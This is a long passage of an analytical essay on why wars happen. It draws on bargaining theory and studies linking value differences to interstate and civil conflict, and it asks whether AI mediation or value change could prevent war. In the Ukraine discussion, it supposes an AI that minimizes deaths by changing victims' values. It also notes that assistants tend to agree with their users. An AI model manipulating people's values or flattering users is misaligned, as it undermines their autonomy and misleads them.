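Shifts in power cause a similar problem. Suppose the communities have 100 to divide in this decade and another 100 in the next, and a war now would decide both. A has a 20% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance in ten years. B expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to demand everything in the second decade, so B can get at most the 100 from the first. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 160 of the 200 and A the other 40, but A can't bind itself to keep that deal once it is strong, so B attacks. Powell (2006) also finds that large, rapid shifts in power may lead to war.

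Advanced AI might cause such a shift. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are not sure that AI could ever make one country that dominant, but the fear alone might provoke a preventive attack.

An ordinary promise isn't convincing because a country can easily make one it doesn't intend to keep. Expensive gestures don't work well either if they cost the same whatever the country does later. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gladly pay for such a gesture to stop them from attacking first. Patell and Guest think penalties that depend on the country's later behaviour are more promising. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But a country that dominated the world might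 hardly miss the assets, and honest leaders might have dishonest successors.

Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow, so that the systems would refuse to help destroy a foreign state. This would constrain the systems without changing people's values. However, developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret system without the rule. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to demonstrate if rivals were certain of American dominance, but more feasible if they were only worried about it.

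Most specific verification mechanisms are also immature, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A government that made them a priority could have minimal versions within months and more robust ones in a few years. But according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), agreements that rely only on verification may become unstable if states fear that a rival could suddenly defect. It proposes building limits into the chips that run AI. Patell and Guest report that such chips might take several years to develop.

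Negotiators might also be AI systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that such systems make commitments to each other based on their values, and consider whether a deal can be justified to every party as well as whether it is profitable. The proposal leaves open how to handle a system that falsely claims to have principles.

### Prizes that are hard to divide

Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are truly indivisible, because people can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The communities can't cut a shrine in half, but they could take turns by having separate prayer hours, and one could give the other water or grazing land in exchange for better hours.

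Suppose the communities draw lots, with a 60% chance that A gets the whole hill. On average A gets 60 and B gets 40, which is better for both than war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 50 to it, so it has a strong reason to ignore the result and attack. Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war, and that the real obstacle is getting them to commit to one.

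Politics can also rule out a division that is possible in theory. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should be king of Spain. The candidates could have reigned in alternate years, but nobody would have accepted that. Fearon adds that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade land as earlier rulers did. This is an important concession because nationalism is partly a matter of values, so values may help determine which compromises people will consider.

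An AI could search through thousands of combinations of hours, payments and guarantees to find one that both councils would accept. Human mediators do similar work, but there are too few of them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a language-model system that helps people prepare for mediation. People often skip this preparation because of cost, lack of time or the shortage of mediators. Some mediators are also learning to use AI, and the Open Knowledge Foundation's newsletter *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) mentions a course for them.

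The exercise with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders is a more relevant trial, because people on both sides of a war used AI to agree on joint demands. But they didn't command any soldiers or have to decide who would give up what.

### Leaders who escape the costs

The example so far has treated each community as one person, but the people who choose war may not be the ones who suffer from it. Blattman names five causes of war: unaccountable leaders, ideology, bias, uncertainty, and unreliability (his word for the commitment problem).

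Suppose A's ruler bears only 1 of the 10 that his community would lose by fighting. He will demand at least 59, so a settlement between 59 and 70 is still possible. But if war would also bring him glory or a firmer hold on power worth 15 to him, he will demand at least 74, which is more than B will accept.

In an interview with Thought Economics, Blattman describes a study of 150 years of votes in the US Congress. Members with sons aged 18 to 24 were quite opposed to conscription, while those with daughters or no children were more willing to vote for war.

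AI can probably do least about this cause. It could help journalists and voters work out whom a war would hurt, but a dictator can ignore them. If he had an AI police force, he would have even less to fear from his people. Blattman thinks the root cause of the war in Ukraine is Putin's twenty-year concentration of power, and he admits that a country can do little to change who holds power in a rival state.

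### When values rule out a deal

Fearon's argument requires both sides to regard fighting itself as a loss. Suppose A's young men believe that dying for the hill will take them to heaven, so that A sees war as a gain of 15 instead of a loss of 10. A then demands at least 75, but B still won't concede more than 70. Better forecasts and guarantees can't help, because nobody is mistaken about the odds or afraid of a broken promise. If A saw war as a gain of only 5, it would settle for 65, and a deal would still be possible.

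A side can also rule out a deal by refusing any division. If A regards 99% of the hill as no better than nothing, B would have to hand over all of it, and B would rather fight. A leader who loves gambling can also prevent a deal, because he may prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, but he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

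Sometimes the values that make war more likely belong to the side being attacked. Blattman notes that Ukrainians refused to accept serious restrictions on their sovereignty even though they at first looked militarily weak, and he compares them to the American revolutionaries. An AI might have made war less likely by persuading Ukrainians to care less about independence. Supporters of the fourth view can reasonably question whether an AI should prevent war this way. An AI that aimed only to minimize deaths might well try to change the victims' values if they were easier to persuade than the attacker.

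### Trading across moral views

Differences in values can also make deals possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that both parties judge better by their own moral views, without either changing those views.

In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group fighting a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group supporting it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. If both give the money to Oxfam instead, each thinks the world is better off, even though they still disagree about guns.

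The trade can work even if the donors disagree about the facts. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks the two original gifts do as much as a single $500 gift to their own cause. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it would for their own cause.

A few people have tried moral trade, though the examples here don't involve groups in violent conflict. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes sometimes passing up meat in return for a vegan friend eating some cheese. In the 2000 and 2004 American elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades. Ord writes that this was presumably because of unresolved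 legal questions.

The communities on the hill could make similar trades. One might care most that nobody digs near its graves, while the other might care most that nobody sells meat on the road during its fast. Each could agree to the other's request without giving up much.

The main obstacle is trust. Christopher needs to know both that Rebecca gives the money to Oxfam and that she would otherwise have given it to the gun-rights group. A receipt can prove only the first. An AI could check the receipts and hold a deposit, but it might know no better than Christopher what Rebecca would have done otherwise.

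In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make moral trade much easier. AI delegates could look for deals on everyone's behalf, and "iron-clad contracts" could remove the need for trust. In an example from MacAskill's Forethought summary, environmentalists keep the Earth's ecosystems while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Both groups get most of what they want, even though they still want different things.

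MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people with similar values may have less to trade. In their example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. Each could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. The two communities are like Annie and Bob, because both revere the same hill. An AI that made their values slightly more alike could make a bargain harder to reach, unless it led them to share the same aim.

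Trade may eventually change values too. Following Aristotle, Ord suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a deal may get used to acting compassionately and so become more compassionate. Communities that keep a bargain about graves and fasts for thirty years might likewise come to respect each other's customs, although nobody set out to change their values.

### Threats

Parties who can trade can also threaten each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she spends his resources on things he doesn't value. In either case, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

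Such threats could destroy more value than trade creates. On many moral views, terrible things matter more than good things of the same size, and some terrible things may take few resources to produce. Suppose opening up trade makes the world 10 units better, but carrying out a threat makes it 1,000 units worse. Trade is then worth having only if it raises the chance that a threat is carried out by less than one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into the problem deeply, but they think even a small risk could cancel much of the benefit.

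Better contracts may not help, because a technology that binds people to their promises could also bind them to their threats. Alice's threat is more frightening if she can prove that a machine will carry it out even if she changes her mind. A law against threats could protect Bob, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and may lose resources to people who make them.

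This gives supporters of deliberate convergence a good argument. Alice can use the animals against Bob because she doesn't care about them. If she did, carrying out the threat would hurt her too. But she would only need to share Bob's horror of cruelty, and they could still disagree about God, justice and the best use of a galaxy.

An AI could also refuse to help people make or carry out threats. But ordinary peace settlements often depend on threats. B lets A have more than half of the hill because A would probably win a war. If A doubled its army, it could demand more, and an AI that helped the two sides find a new settlement would be helping A gain from its military strength. A settlement that everyone prefers to war may therefore still be unjust. The weaker community might accept it to save lives, but reasonably resent it for generations.

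### AI that recognises conflicts of values

*Values in Conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), suggests a way for AI to help without taking sides. IFIT wants AI systems to be "values-literate", meaning able to recognise when people have different values and help them deal with the differences. The stated goal is to help groups that don't share values understand each other better.

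IFIT sketches a test with five parts, each scored from 0 to 3. They measure whether a system notices a conflict of values, treats reasonable opposing values as legitimate, suggests ways to accommodate both, helps users see the other side's perspective, and recognises the assumptions behind its own answers. An adviser that treated the hill only as a land registry matter would score 0 on noticing the conflict. One that told both councils to "meet halfway" without asking what the hill meant to them would score 0 on suggesting ways to accommodate both. To get full marks on that part, it would have to propose something concrete, such as a schedule of prayer hours that suits both faiths.

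Another suggested use is a simulation in which AI agents represent different factions, so that mediators can explore settlements before proposing them to real people. IFIT also wants chatbots to follow the predominant values of a user's place and culture by default. This might make their advice more useful, but it could work against mutual understanding. AI assistants already tend to agree with their users, and if each community had a chatbot that started from its own assumptions, people might hear less about the other community's views than they do now.

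IFIT describes the test as incomplete and has only begun to collect the kinds of values that a system would need to recognise. A high score would show that a system gives good answers, but not that people who read them become more willing to settle.

IFIT's test also comes closer to changing values than the name "values-literate" suggests. Someone who learns to see the other shrine as its worshippers do may come to care about it. If the adviser openly invites people to try this and accepts whatever they conclude, any change in their values is a by-product of understanding.

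### People who reject compromise

Some people will refuse every settlement an AI proposes. It may be hard to distinguish them from people who are bluffing, because a side that convinces the AI it can't compromise is likely to get a better offer. The AI should therefore not believe every claim that a demand is sacred. But it also should not assume that money will persuade everyone, since experiments on sacred values suggest that offering people money can make them angrier.

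People who reject one compromise may accept another. A priest who would never sell his community's right to the hill might agree to stay away on certain days out of respect for the dead. Even people who refuse any agreement may keep the peace if they expect to lose a war. A community can leave the road alone for a century because police patrol it, while still believing that the whole hill belongs to it.

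The position fails with people who reject any compromise and are willing to die for their cause. They would see sharing the hill as a sin and a treaty as only a chance to rearm. More accurate forecasts won't discourage people who expect to be rewarded for dying, and they intend to keep a monitored agreement only as long as they must. If there are only a few such people, the adviser can help everyone else reach a settlement and protect it from them. If they run one of the councils, no settlement is possible until they lose power or come to believe it is acceptable to live beside people they think are wrong. An AI that tried to persuade them of this would be trying to change their values, even if it never mentioned the hill.

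## Do countries with different values fight more?

Persuading a council's supporters to live beside people they think are wrong would do most for peace if differences in values cause wars. Economists and political scientists have tested whether they do, using data on two centuries of conflicts between states. Some found that similar countries fight more, and others found that they fight less.

Most of these studies count *militarized interstate disputes*, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The disputes range from quarrels over fishing to the world wars. Researchers compare pairs of countries and test whether the more dissimilar pairs had more disputes, after controlling for factors such as distance, trade and military strength.

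In the best-known prediction, made in 1993, the political scientist Samuel Huntington expected the main conflicts after the Cold War to divide "civilizations", very large cultural groups that he defined mostly by religion. In data from 1950 to 2001, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006), in *Identity and Conflict*, found that two countries from different civilizations were less likely to have a dispute than two from the same civilization. In an average year, 0.4% of pairs from different civilizations had a dispute, compared with 1.2% of pairs within a civilization. Pairs from different civilizations still accounted for 63% of disputes, because they made up 84% of all pairs.

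Distance may explain much of that gap, since neighbours often belong to the same civilization and have more to quarrel about. Russett, Oneal and Cox studied the years 1950 to 1992 in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?* (2000). After controlling for borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade, they found that two countries from different civilizations were no more likely to clash than two from the same one.

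### Two sandwiches and a television

Similarity can make people more or less likely to fight, depending on what they are fighting over. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013), in *War and Relatedness*, imagine two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If both love ham, they may fight over it. If one prefers chicken, both can have what they want. The room also has one television, which they must share. If they like the same shows, they have no reason to fight over the remote.

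Francis and Charles both wanted Milan, and only one of them could have it. The communities on the hill have the same problem with the land, which only one of them can own. They also have a second problem, because both have to live with whatever rules govern the road.

Spolaore and Wacziarg apply the sandwich example to war. One state holds a prize, such as a province, that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each state prefers one type, and war is damaging enough that a state will fight only for a prize of the type it prefers. War therefore breaks out only if the prize is the type both states prefer. This happens half the time if the states always have the same preference, and a quarter of the time if their preferences are unrelated.

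The model then links preferences to ancestry. Suppose each population has a 90% chance of inheriting its parent population's preference and a 10% chance of switching. Two populations that split from the same parent will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two that share only a grandparent will agree about 70% of the time. Their chances of war over a given prize are half those figures, 41% and 35%. The model therefore predicts that more closely related populations will fight more over land and resources, but less over policies that both must live under.

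In the basic model, states cannot negotiate. Real states that want the same province usually have possible settlements that both prefer to war, so similar tastes give them something to quarrel about without making war inevitable.

### Ancestry as a stand-in for values

To test the model, Spolaore and Wacziarg used genetic distance, which measures how much two populations differ in gene variants that natural selection doesn't affect. These differences build up at a fairly steady rate, so they show roughly how long ago the populations separated. The Danes and the English are one of the closest pairs. Spolaore and Wacziarg's reasoning is that peoples who separated recently have had less time to develop different tastes and customs. They don't claim that these genes make people fight.

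The main comparison covers 13,175 pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. About 5.65% of the pairs had a dispute in that period that went at least as far as a display of force. Pairs that were one standard deviation further apart genetically were 69% less likely to have had one. Much of this was due to geography, because genetically distant populations tend to live far apart, which makes it hard for their armies to reach each other. After Spolaore and Wacziarg allowed for borders, distance, seas and colonial ties, the figure fell to 23.84%, which would reduce the average chance of a dispute from 5.65% to about 4.3%.

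Past wars might also have affected how closely related countries' populations are, because conquerors settle and have children. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore repeated the calculation with an *instrument*, a variable that predicts genetic distance today but could not have been changed by modern wars. They used the genetic distance between the peoples who lived in each country in 1500. The figure rose to 36.79%, probably because those older populations are easier to match to countries.

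These results are about whether a pair of countries *ever* had a dispute in 186 years. In yearly data for 1953 to 2000, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance went with only a 6.58% lower risk. Some evidence suggests that the pattern reversed among countries that share a border, so neighbours like the two communities might be an exception, but the sample has too few such pairs to be sure.

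Ancestry is only a rough guide to values. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study in which genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 questions about life, family, religion and morals. But other researchers have found closely related groups whose answers differ widely.

Spolaore and Wacziarg also found that closely related countries had more disputes about each other's governments and policies, as well as more disputes over territory. The first finding fits the model poorly. If similar tastes prevent fights over the television, related countries should have fewer disputes about government and policy. Related countries may have more to do with each other in ways that distance and trade figures don't measure.

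The published version of *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) adds a second explanation. A ruler has more reason to seize land or resources from people like his own subjects, because he can more easily choose laws that suit both groups and expects fewer disputes afterwards. Spolaore and Wacziarg found support for both explanations in conflicts over natural resources and in changes of territory, including decolonization.

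### Language, religion and survey answers

Bove and Gokmen (2017), in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, came to the opposite conclusion using data from about 1950 to 2001 and five measures of cultural distance. Two of the measures count how many of up to 139 language features, such as points of grammar, differ between countries. Two others use the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national attitudes to hierarchy, uncertainty, competition and individualism. The last uses the World Values Survey to compare how traditional or secular people are, and how much weight they give to survival or to self-expression.

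On all five measures, pairs of countries that were further apart had more disputes, although the result for official languages could easily have been due to chance. The increases ranged from 10% to 129% of the average risk of a dispute, which was about 0.66% a year.

That range is misleading because each percentage is for one unit on a different scale. One unit on the language scale is the full range from a pair of languages that share every feature to a pair that share none. For one standard deviation, the step Spolaore and Wacziarg used, the increases are roughly 5% and 13% for the language measures, 13% and 9% for the Hofstede measures, and 44% for the World Values Survey.

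The last figure matters most here because the survey asks people directly about their values. It is also the least certain, because it rests on 4,568 yearly observations of country pairs, compared with about 200,000 for language, and a link that strong would turn up about 7% of the time by chance. The evidence was somewhat firmer with another set of controls. But Bove and Gokmen also found that cultural distance had no effect on whether a dispute escalated once it had begun.

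Similar survey answers also don't show that two countries share an aim. People at the traditional end of the scale tend to have strong national pride, so two nationalistic rivals could count as having similar values.

Gartzke and Gleditsch recorded whether the largest groups in two countries shared a religion, language or ethnicity. Countries with the same main religion had about 32% lower odds of starting a dispute with each other. But a shared language went with 53% higher odds, and a shared ethnicity with 37% higher odds. They suggest that very similar states often compete for the same legitimacy, as the governments in Beijing and Taipei have both claimed to be the true China.

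Even the result for religion varied by faith. Pairs of mainly Christian countries had fewer disputes than mixed pairs, while pairs of mainly Muslim or mainly Buddhist countries had more. After 1992, a Muslim and a Christian country were less likely to clash than two Muslim countries. Disputes were also more likely when the largest religious or language group in one country was the second largest in the other. These disputes may be about how a government treats a minority, which could cause conflict whatever the two countries' average values were.

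Gartzke and Gleditsch also compared how governments voted in the United Nations General Assembly. Governments that voted alike had fewer disputes, and once the analysis accounted for voting, pairs of Christian countries no longer stood out as peaceful. This suggests that agreement on policy matters more than a common religion. But governments vote with their allies and trading partners as well as with those who share their values.

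### Shared stories

*Brave Old World* (D'Amato and Russo, 2025) compares countries by their folktales. It uses a catalogue by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin of about 2,500 story elements, or motifs, from 958 ethnic groups. D'Amato and Russo used software to measure how similar each pair of groups' motifs were, and averaged the results for each pair of countries. They then looked at disputes from 1816 to 2010.

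*On the Historical Roots of Interstate Conflicts* (D'Amato and Russo, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports that a pair of countries at the 75th percentile of folklore similarity had about a 34% lower chance of a dispute in a given year than a pair at the 25th. The gap in similarity is roughly that between the pair Mexico and Spain, which share much folklore, and the pair Indonesia and Belize, which share little. When D'Amato and Russo counted only groups whose ancestral homes lay inside each country's present borders, the chance was 23.7% lower.

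D'Amato and Russo think that shared stories reflect shared expectations about how people keep promises, punish cheats and respond to threats. Governments that share these expectations would be less likely to misread each other. Such misreading is one cause of failed bargaining, and an AI might address it without changing what anybody wants.

To check their explanation, D'Amato and Russo repeated the test with motifs about promises, reputation and revenge, and found the same link. They found no link with motifs about armies and war. But the check adds little, because the first set of motifs gave country scores very similar to those from the whole catalogue (a correlation of 0.86). They also found that countries with similar folklore were more likely to end a conflict by negotiation, which is stronger support for their explanation.

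### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what they compare, what they count and what else they allow for.

| Study | Measure of difference | Outcome and years | Main controls | More different pairs had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spolaore and Wacziarg | Ancestry | Whether the pair ever had a dispute, 1816–2001 | Geography and colonial ties; also trade and democracy in yearly data | Fewer disputes |
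| Gartzke and Gleditsch | Main religion, language and ethnicity | Start of a dispute, 1950–2001 | Distance, trade, democracy, power, alliances | More for religion, fewer for language and ethnicity |
| Bove and Gokmen | Language, Hofstede's scores, survey answers | Dispute in a given year, about 1950–2001 | Much the same, plus UN votes in the main model | More disputes |
| D'Amato and Russo | Folklore | Dispute in a given year, 1816–2010 | Ancestry, language, religion, geography, democracy, income | More disputes |

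Only Bove and Gokmen measure values, and only with three of their five measures. The other measures are of ancestry, group labels, languages or old stories, which may be related to values but are not values themselves. Bove and Gokmen's measures also overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.40 between the survey measure and the main Hofstede measure.

Some of the results are therefore compatible. When D'Amato and Russo analysed ancestry and folklore together, each still had its own effect. Closely related peoples fought more, and peoples with similar stories fought less. This may be because related peoples want the same things, while peoples with similar stories understand each other's threats and offers. If so, neighbours would be least likely to fight when they want different things but can easily predict each other's behaviour.

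The two findings about language may also be compatible. Only about 4% of country pairs share a main language. Gartzke and Gleditsch compared those pairs with all the others, whereas Bove and Gokmen measured degrees of difference across all pairs. Countries that share a language may be unusually likely to claim the same people or land, while among the remaining pairs, disputes may be more common when the languages differ more.

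The choice of controls can also hide an effect. Suppose shared values lead two countries to form an alliance, and the alliance keeps the peace. A researcher who compares only countries with the same alliance status will miss part of the effect of shared values. But countries often form alliances for reasons unrelated to values, such as fear of the same enemy. A researcher who ignores alliances may then credit shared values with peace that the alliances produced, and no choice of controls removes both problems.

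### Shared ideology

Political ideology is closer than ancestry to what people usually mean by values. *Ideology and international conflict* (Hundley, 2020) found that ideologically similar states had fewer disputes over policies and fewer over who governs a country. Hundley argues that governments with different ideologies may try to overthrow each other because they dislike the other's system or fear that its success will inspire their own citizens. This fits the television example better than the ancestry results did, because the dispute is over which ideology people should live under.

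Ordinary people also seem to react to a foreign country's ideology. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) combines an analysis of past disputes with four survey experiments in two countries. People saw countries that shared their left-wing or right-wing outlook as less threatening, and were less willing to support sanctions or force against them. They were especially reluctant when the other country was also a democracy. An earlier version, *The Left-Wing Peace & The Right-Wing Peace* (2025), used two experiments with Americans and attributed the effect to bias against outsiders.

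### The democratic peace

The best evidence that similarity goes with peace is that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with each other. *Permanent Friends?* (Gartzke and Weisiger, 2012) describes this as one of the most widely accepted findings in political science. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that pairs of democracies had fewer disputes even after controlling for how closely related the countries were, so common ancestry doesn't explain the pattern.

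Critics still question the early cases, pointing to several nineteenth-century crises in which democracies nearly went to war with each other. A standard dataset also gives the United States of the late 1840s a perfect score for democracy, although the country had slavery and women couldn't vote. A few scholars deny that there is a democratic peace at all, but most of the dispute is about why it exists.

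One explanation for peace between democracies is that they share values. Democrats are used to settling disagreements by compromise and expect other democrats to do the same. Other explanations rely on institutions. For example, voters can punish a leader who loses a war. A leader who makes a public threat may also lose support by backing down, which gives other governments more reason to believe the threat. If these explanations are right, democracies might stay at peace even if their citizens cared about very different things.

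Peace among autocracies complicates both explanations. Gartzke and Weisiger review studies in which a democracy and an autocracy fought each other more than two democracies or two autocracies did. Having the same type of government reduces fighting less among autocracies than among democracies, and at least one study found no effect among autocracies. If the effect is real, elections or habits of compromise can't be the whole explanation for why similar governments fight less. Autocrats might stay at peace because they share an interest in surviving revolts at home, which doesn't require them to agree about what is good.

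*The Suffragist Peace* (Trager 2024) presents evidence that votes for women, and not just democracy itself, caused the democratic peace. In survey experiments, men and women differ on average in their support for using force. Trager argues that giving women the vote therefore changed which preferences counted in decisions about war. If this is correct, a change in institutions made countries more peaceful without first changing anyone's values.

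Many countries gave women the vote in the same decades that they grew richer and joined alliances, so the effect of suffrage is hard to isolate. Still, the argument shows how two populations with the same range of opinions could behave differently because different people hold power.

### Does race explain the survey results?

Survey experiments can separate the effect of democracy from the effects of whatever usually comes with it. In the standard version, researchers describe a country that is about to develop nuclear weapons. They tell some people, chosen at random, that it is a democracy and the others that it isn't, then ask whether to attack it. People in the United States, Britain and many other countries have been less willing to attack the democracy.

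Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that race explains much of this. They think Americans who read the word "democracy" tend to imagine a mostly white country and are reluctant to attack it for that reason.

In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the data and disagree. In one earlier experiment, 16% of people thought the country was probably mostly white when it was described as a democracy, compared with 6% when it was described as a non-democracy. So the word "democracy" affected people's guesses about race when researchers asked, but most people still didn't assume that a democracy was white. Some participants described the country in their own words before being asked about race, and none mentioned skin colour.

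The main test compared people who were told the country's racial makeup with people who weren't. If race were the real explanation, stating it should have made democracy matter much less. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support for an attack by 0.31 points on the survey's scale among people who weren't told its racial makeup, and by 0.25 points among those who were. The difference could easily be due to chance. People were also not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one.

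The results of a second, larger survey were less clear. Democracy seemed to matter somewhat less when the country was mostly nonwhite, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Race may therefore explain some of the effect, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains most of it.

The experiments also show that regime type changes how threatening people think a country is and how wrong they think it would be to attack it. But respondents give up nothing by opposing an attack on an imaginary country, and presidents don't always follow public opinion.

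### When everyone is similar

If an AI made countries more alike, each further step might do less for peace. Gartzke and Weisiger argue that the effect of a similarity depends on how many countries share it. When democracies are few and weak, powerful autocracies threaten them all, so fighting each other is too dangerous. As democracies become more common, the threat shrinks, and they begin to notice their remaining differences.

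Suppose 10 countries out of 100 are democracies. Each democracy has 9 possible allies and 90 autocracies to worry about. If 90 are democracies, each has 89 fellow democracies and only 10 autocracies to worry about. Being a democracy no longer shows which countries will support each other, and the democracies still have to divide up fishing grounds, markets and influence.

There is some evidence that the democratic peace weakened after the Cold War, as this argument predicts. But other researchers have found that the spread of democracy made even non-democracies more likely to settle disputes without force. Gartzke and Weisiger reply that economic development better explains the worldwide decline in conflict. Democracy and wealth spread over much the same period, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

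Gartzke and Weisiger's argument is about political systems, but it would apply to other kinds of similarity too. Two branches of one faith may cooperate while a larger religion threatens them both, then quarrel over doctrine once the threat has gone. An AI that judged its efforts by the first few years of convergence could greatly overestimate how much further convergence would reduce conflict. Even if the argument is right, more similarity wouldn't necessarily cause more war overall, since democracies could still fight each other less than they fight autocracies.

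### Would changing values prevent wars?

Even a perfect estimate of the correlation between value differences and disputes would not show what would happen if an AI changed people's values. One reason is that war can change values. D'Amato and Russo point out that people who have recently lost a war may put more weight on revenge in their survey answers. Two countries could then appear to have very different values because they fought, and making their answers similar again would not remove the original cause of the war.

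A third factor, such as trade, may also cause both similarity and peace. Two countries that trade freely may both grow richer, become more tolerant and lose interest in fighting. If an AI made them more tolerant without the trade, it might reduce conflict much less than the correlation suggests.

Researchers use ancestry and folklore partly because modern wars can't have changed them much, but an AI can't change them either. Survey answers are closer to what an AI might influence, but they are also the measure most exposed to reverse causation. The experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning descriptions of a foreign country, but they change what people believe about that country rather than what they value.

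The possible benefit is also small for most pairs of countries. On Bove and Gokmen's main Hofstede measure, each extra unit of distance between two countries, about one standard deviation, is associated with 13.6% more disputes. If the whole link were causal, bringing an average pair one unit closer would prevent roughly one dispute every 1,100 years, and most disputes never become wars. Preventing even one great war could justify an enormous effort, but an AI would do better to concentrate on dangerous rivals than to bring the whole world closer. The average across all pairs may be a poor guide to how those rivals would respond.

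A better test would follow the same pairs of countries for decades and check whether they had fewer disputes after their values converged for a reason unrelated to those disputes, such as a school reform. Even a clear result might not apply to values changed by an AI. Countries that grow alike through trade and migration also gain customers, relatives and translators across the border, and an AI that changed people's values would not give them these ties.

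## Ideology in civil war and mass killing

Since 1945, wars within countries have killed far more people than wars between them. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths. Over the same years, more than 120 civil wars killed at least 16 million people. The median war between states lasted about three months, while the median civil war lasted six years.

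People in one country have to share a government, which decides what language the schools use and whose holy days are public holidays. This might make differences in values more dangerous within a country than between countries. Spolaore and Wacziarg still expected mixed results, because groups within a state fight over land and oil as well as laws.

An AI trying to prevent civil wars would need to know whether the danger comes from how much people's values differ or from what some of them believe. Bringing everyone's values a little closer together might help if the size of the differences is the problem. But if a few doctrines cause most of the violence, people could keep disagreeing about nearly everything else.

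### Many groups or two large ones

Researchers have two common ways of measuring how divided a country is. *Fractionalization* is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, and it rises with the number of groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of *s*² over all groups, where *s* is a group's share of the population. *Polarization* is highest when a country consists of two groups of equal size. *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) measures it as 4 times the sum of *s*²(1 − *s*).

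| Groups in the country | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| One of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Two of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three of 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The country with ten groups is the most diverse, but it's no more polarized than the one where one group makes up nine tenths of the population. None of the ten groups can rule alone, so their politicians need allies from other groups, and a rebel leader would have trouble uniting them. In the country split into two halves, each half can hope to capture the state and has reason to fear that the other will.

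Fearon and Laitin found that, among countries with similar incomes, ethnically or religiously diverse ones were no more likely than homogeneous ones to have a civil war break out. A fairly diverse country richer than 80% of the others had about a 5% chance of a new civil war within five years, compared with about 18% for a fairly homogeneous country poorer than 80% of the others.

Yet Fearon and Laitin classed about 60% of the wars as ethnic, meaning that the fighters had mobilized mainly along ethnic lines. They argue that ethnic grievances are common almost everywhere, while the conditions for guerrilla warfare are not. Rebels do best where the state is poor and badly organized, the population is large and there are mountains to hide in. Many of these wars involved only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels. The rebels didn't need to be popular, because they knew the people in each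 village and could punish anyone who informed on them.

Changing a whole population's values may be a poor way for an AI to prevent civil war, because a rebellion needs so few people. In a country of 20 million, 2,000 fighters are one person in 10,000. Paying the rural police properly might do more to prevent war.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol agreed that fractionalization doesn't predict civil war but found that polarization does. They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 1999 in five-year periods. An increase in polarization from the average to one standard deviation above it was associated with a 67% higher probability of civil war. Guatemala, which had a long civil war, shows the difference between the two measures. Its population was 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups, so it had middling fractionalization (0.52) but nearly the highest possible polarization (0.96).

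They measured whether a war was going on in a given period, whereas Fearon and Laitin measured whether one started. A twenty-year war therefore counts at least four times in their data and once in Fearon and Laitin's. Polarization may therefore prolong wars more than it starts them. Critics who counted only the starts of wars and classified the groups differently have challenged the result.

The polarization index also does not measure values. A population split into two equal groups would score 1 even if the groups agreed about everything. Researchers have to measure the distance between groups' values separately to find out whether it matters.

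### What the groups are fighting over

*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) adds a measure of the distance between groups, based on the family tree of languages. Spanish and Catalan share seven branchings before they separate, while Spanish and Basque separate at the first. The paper avoids measuring attitudes directly because past fighting may have driven them apart.

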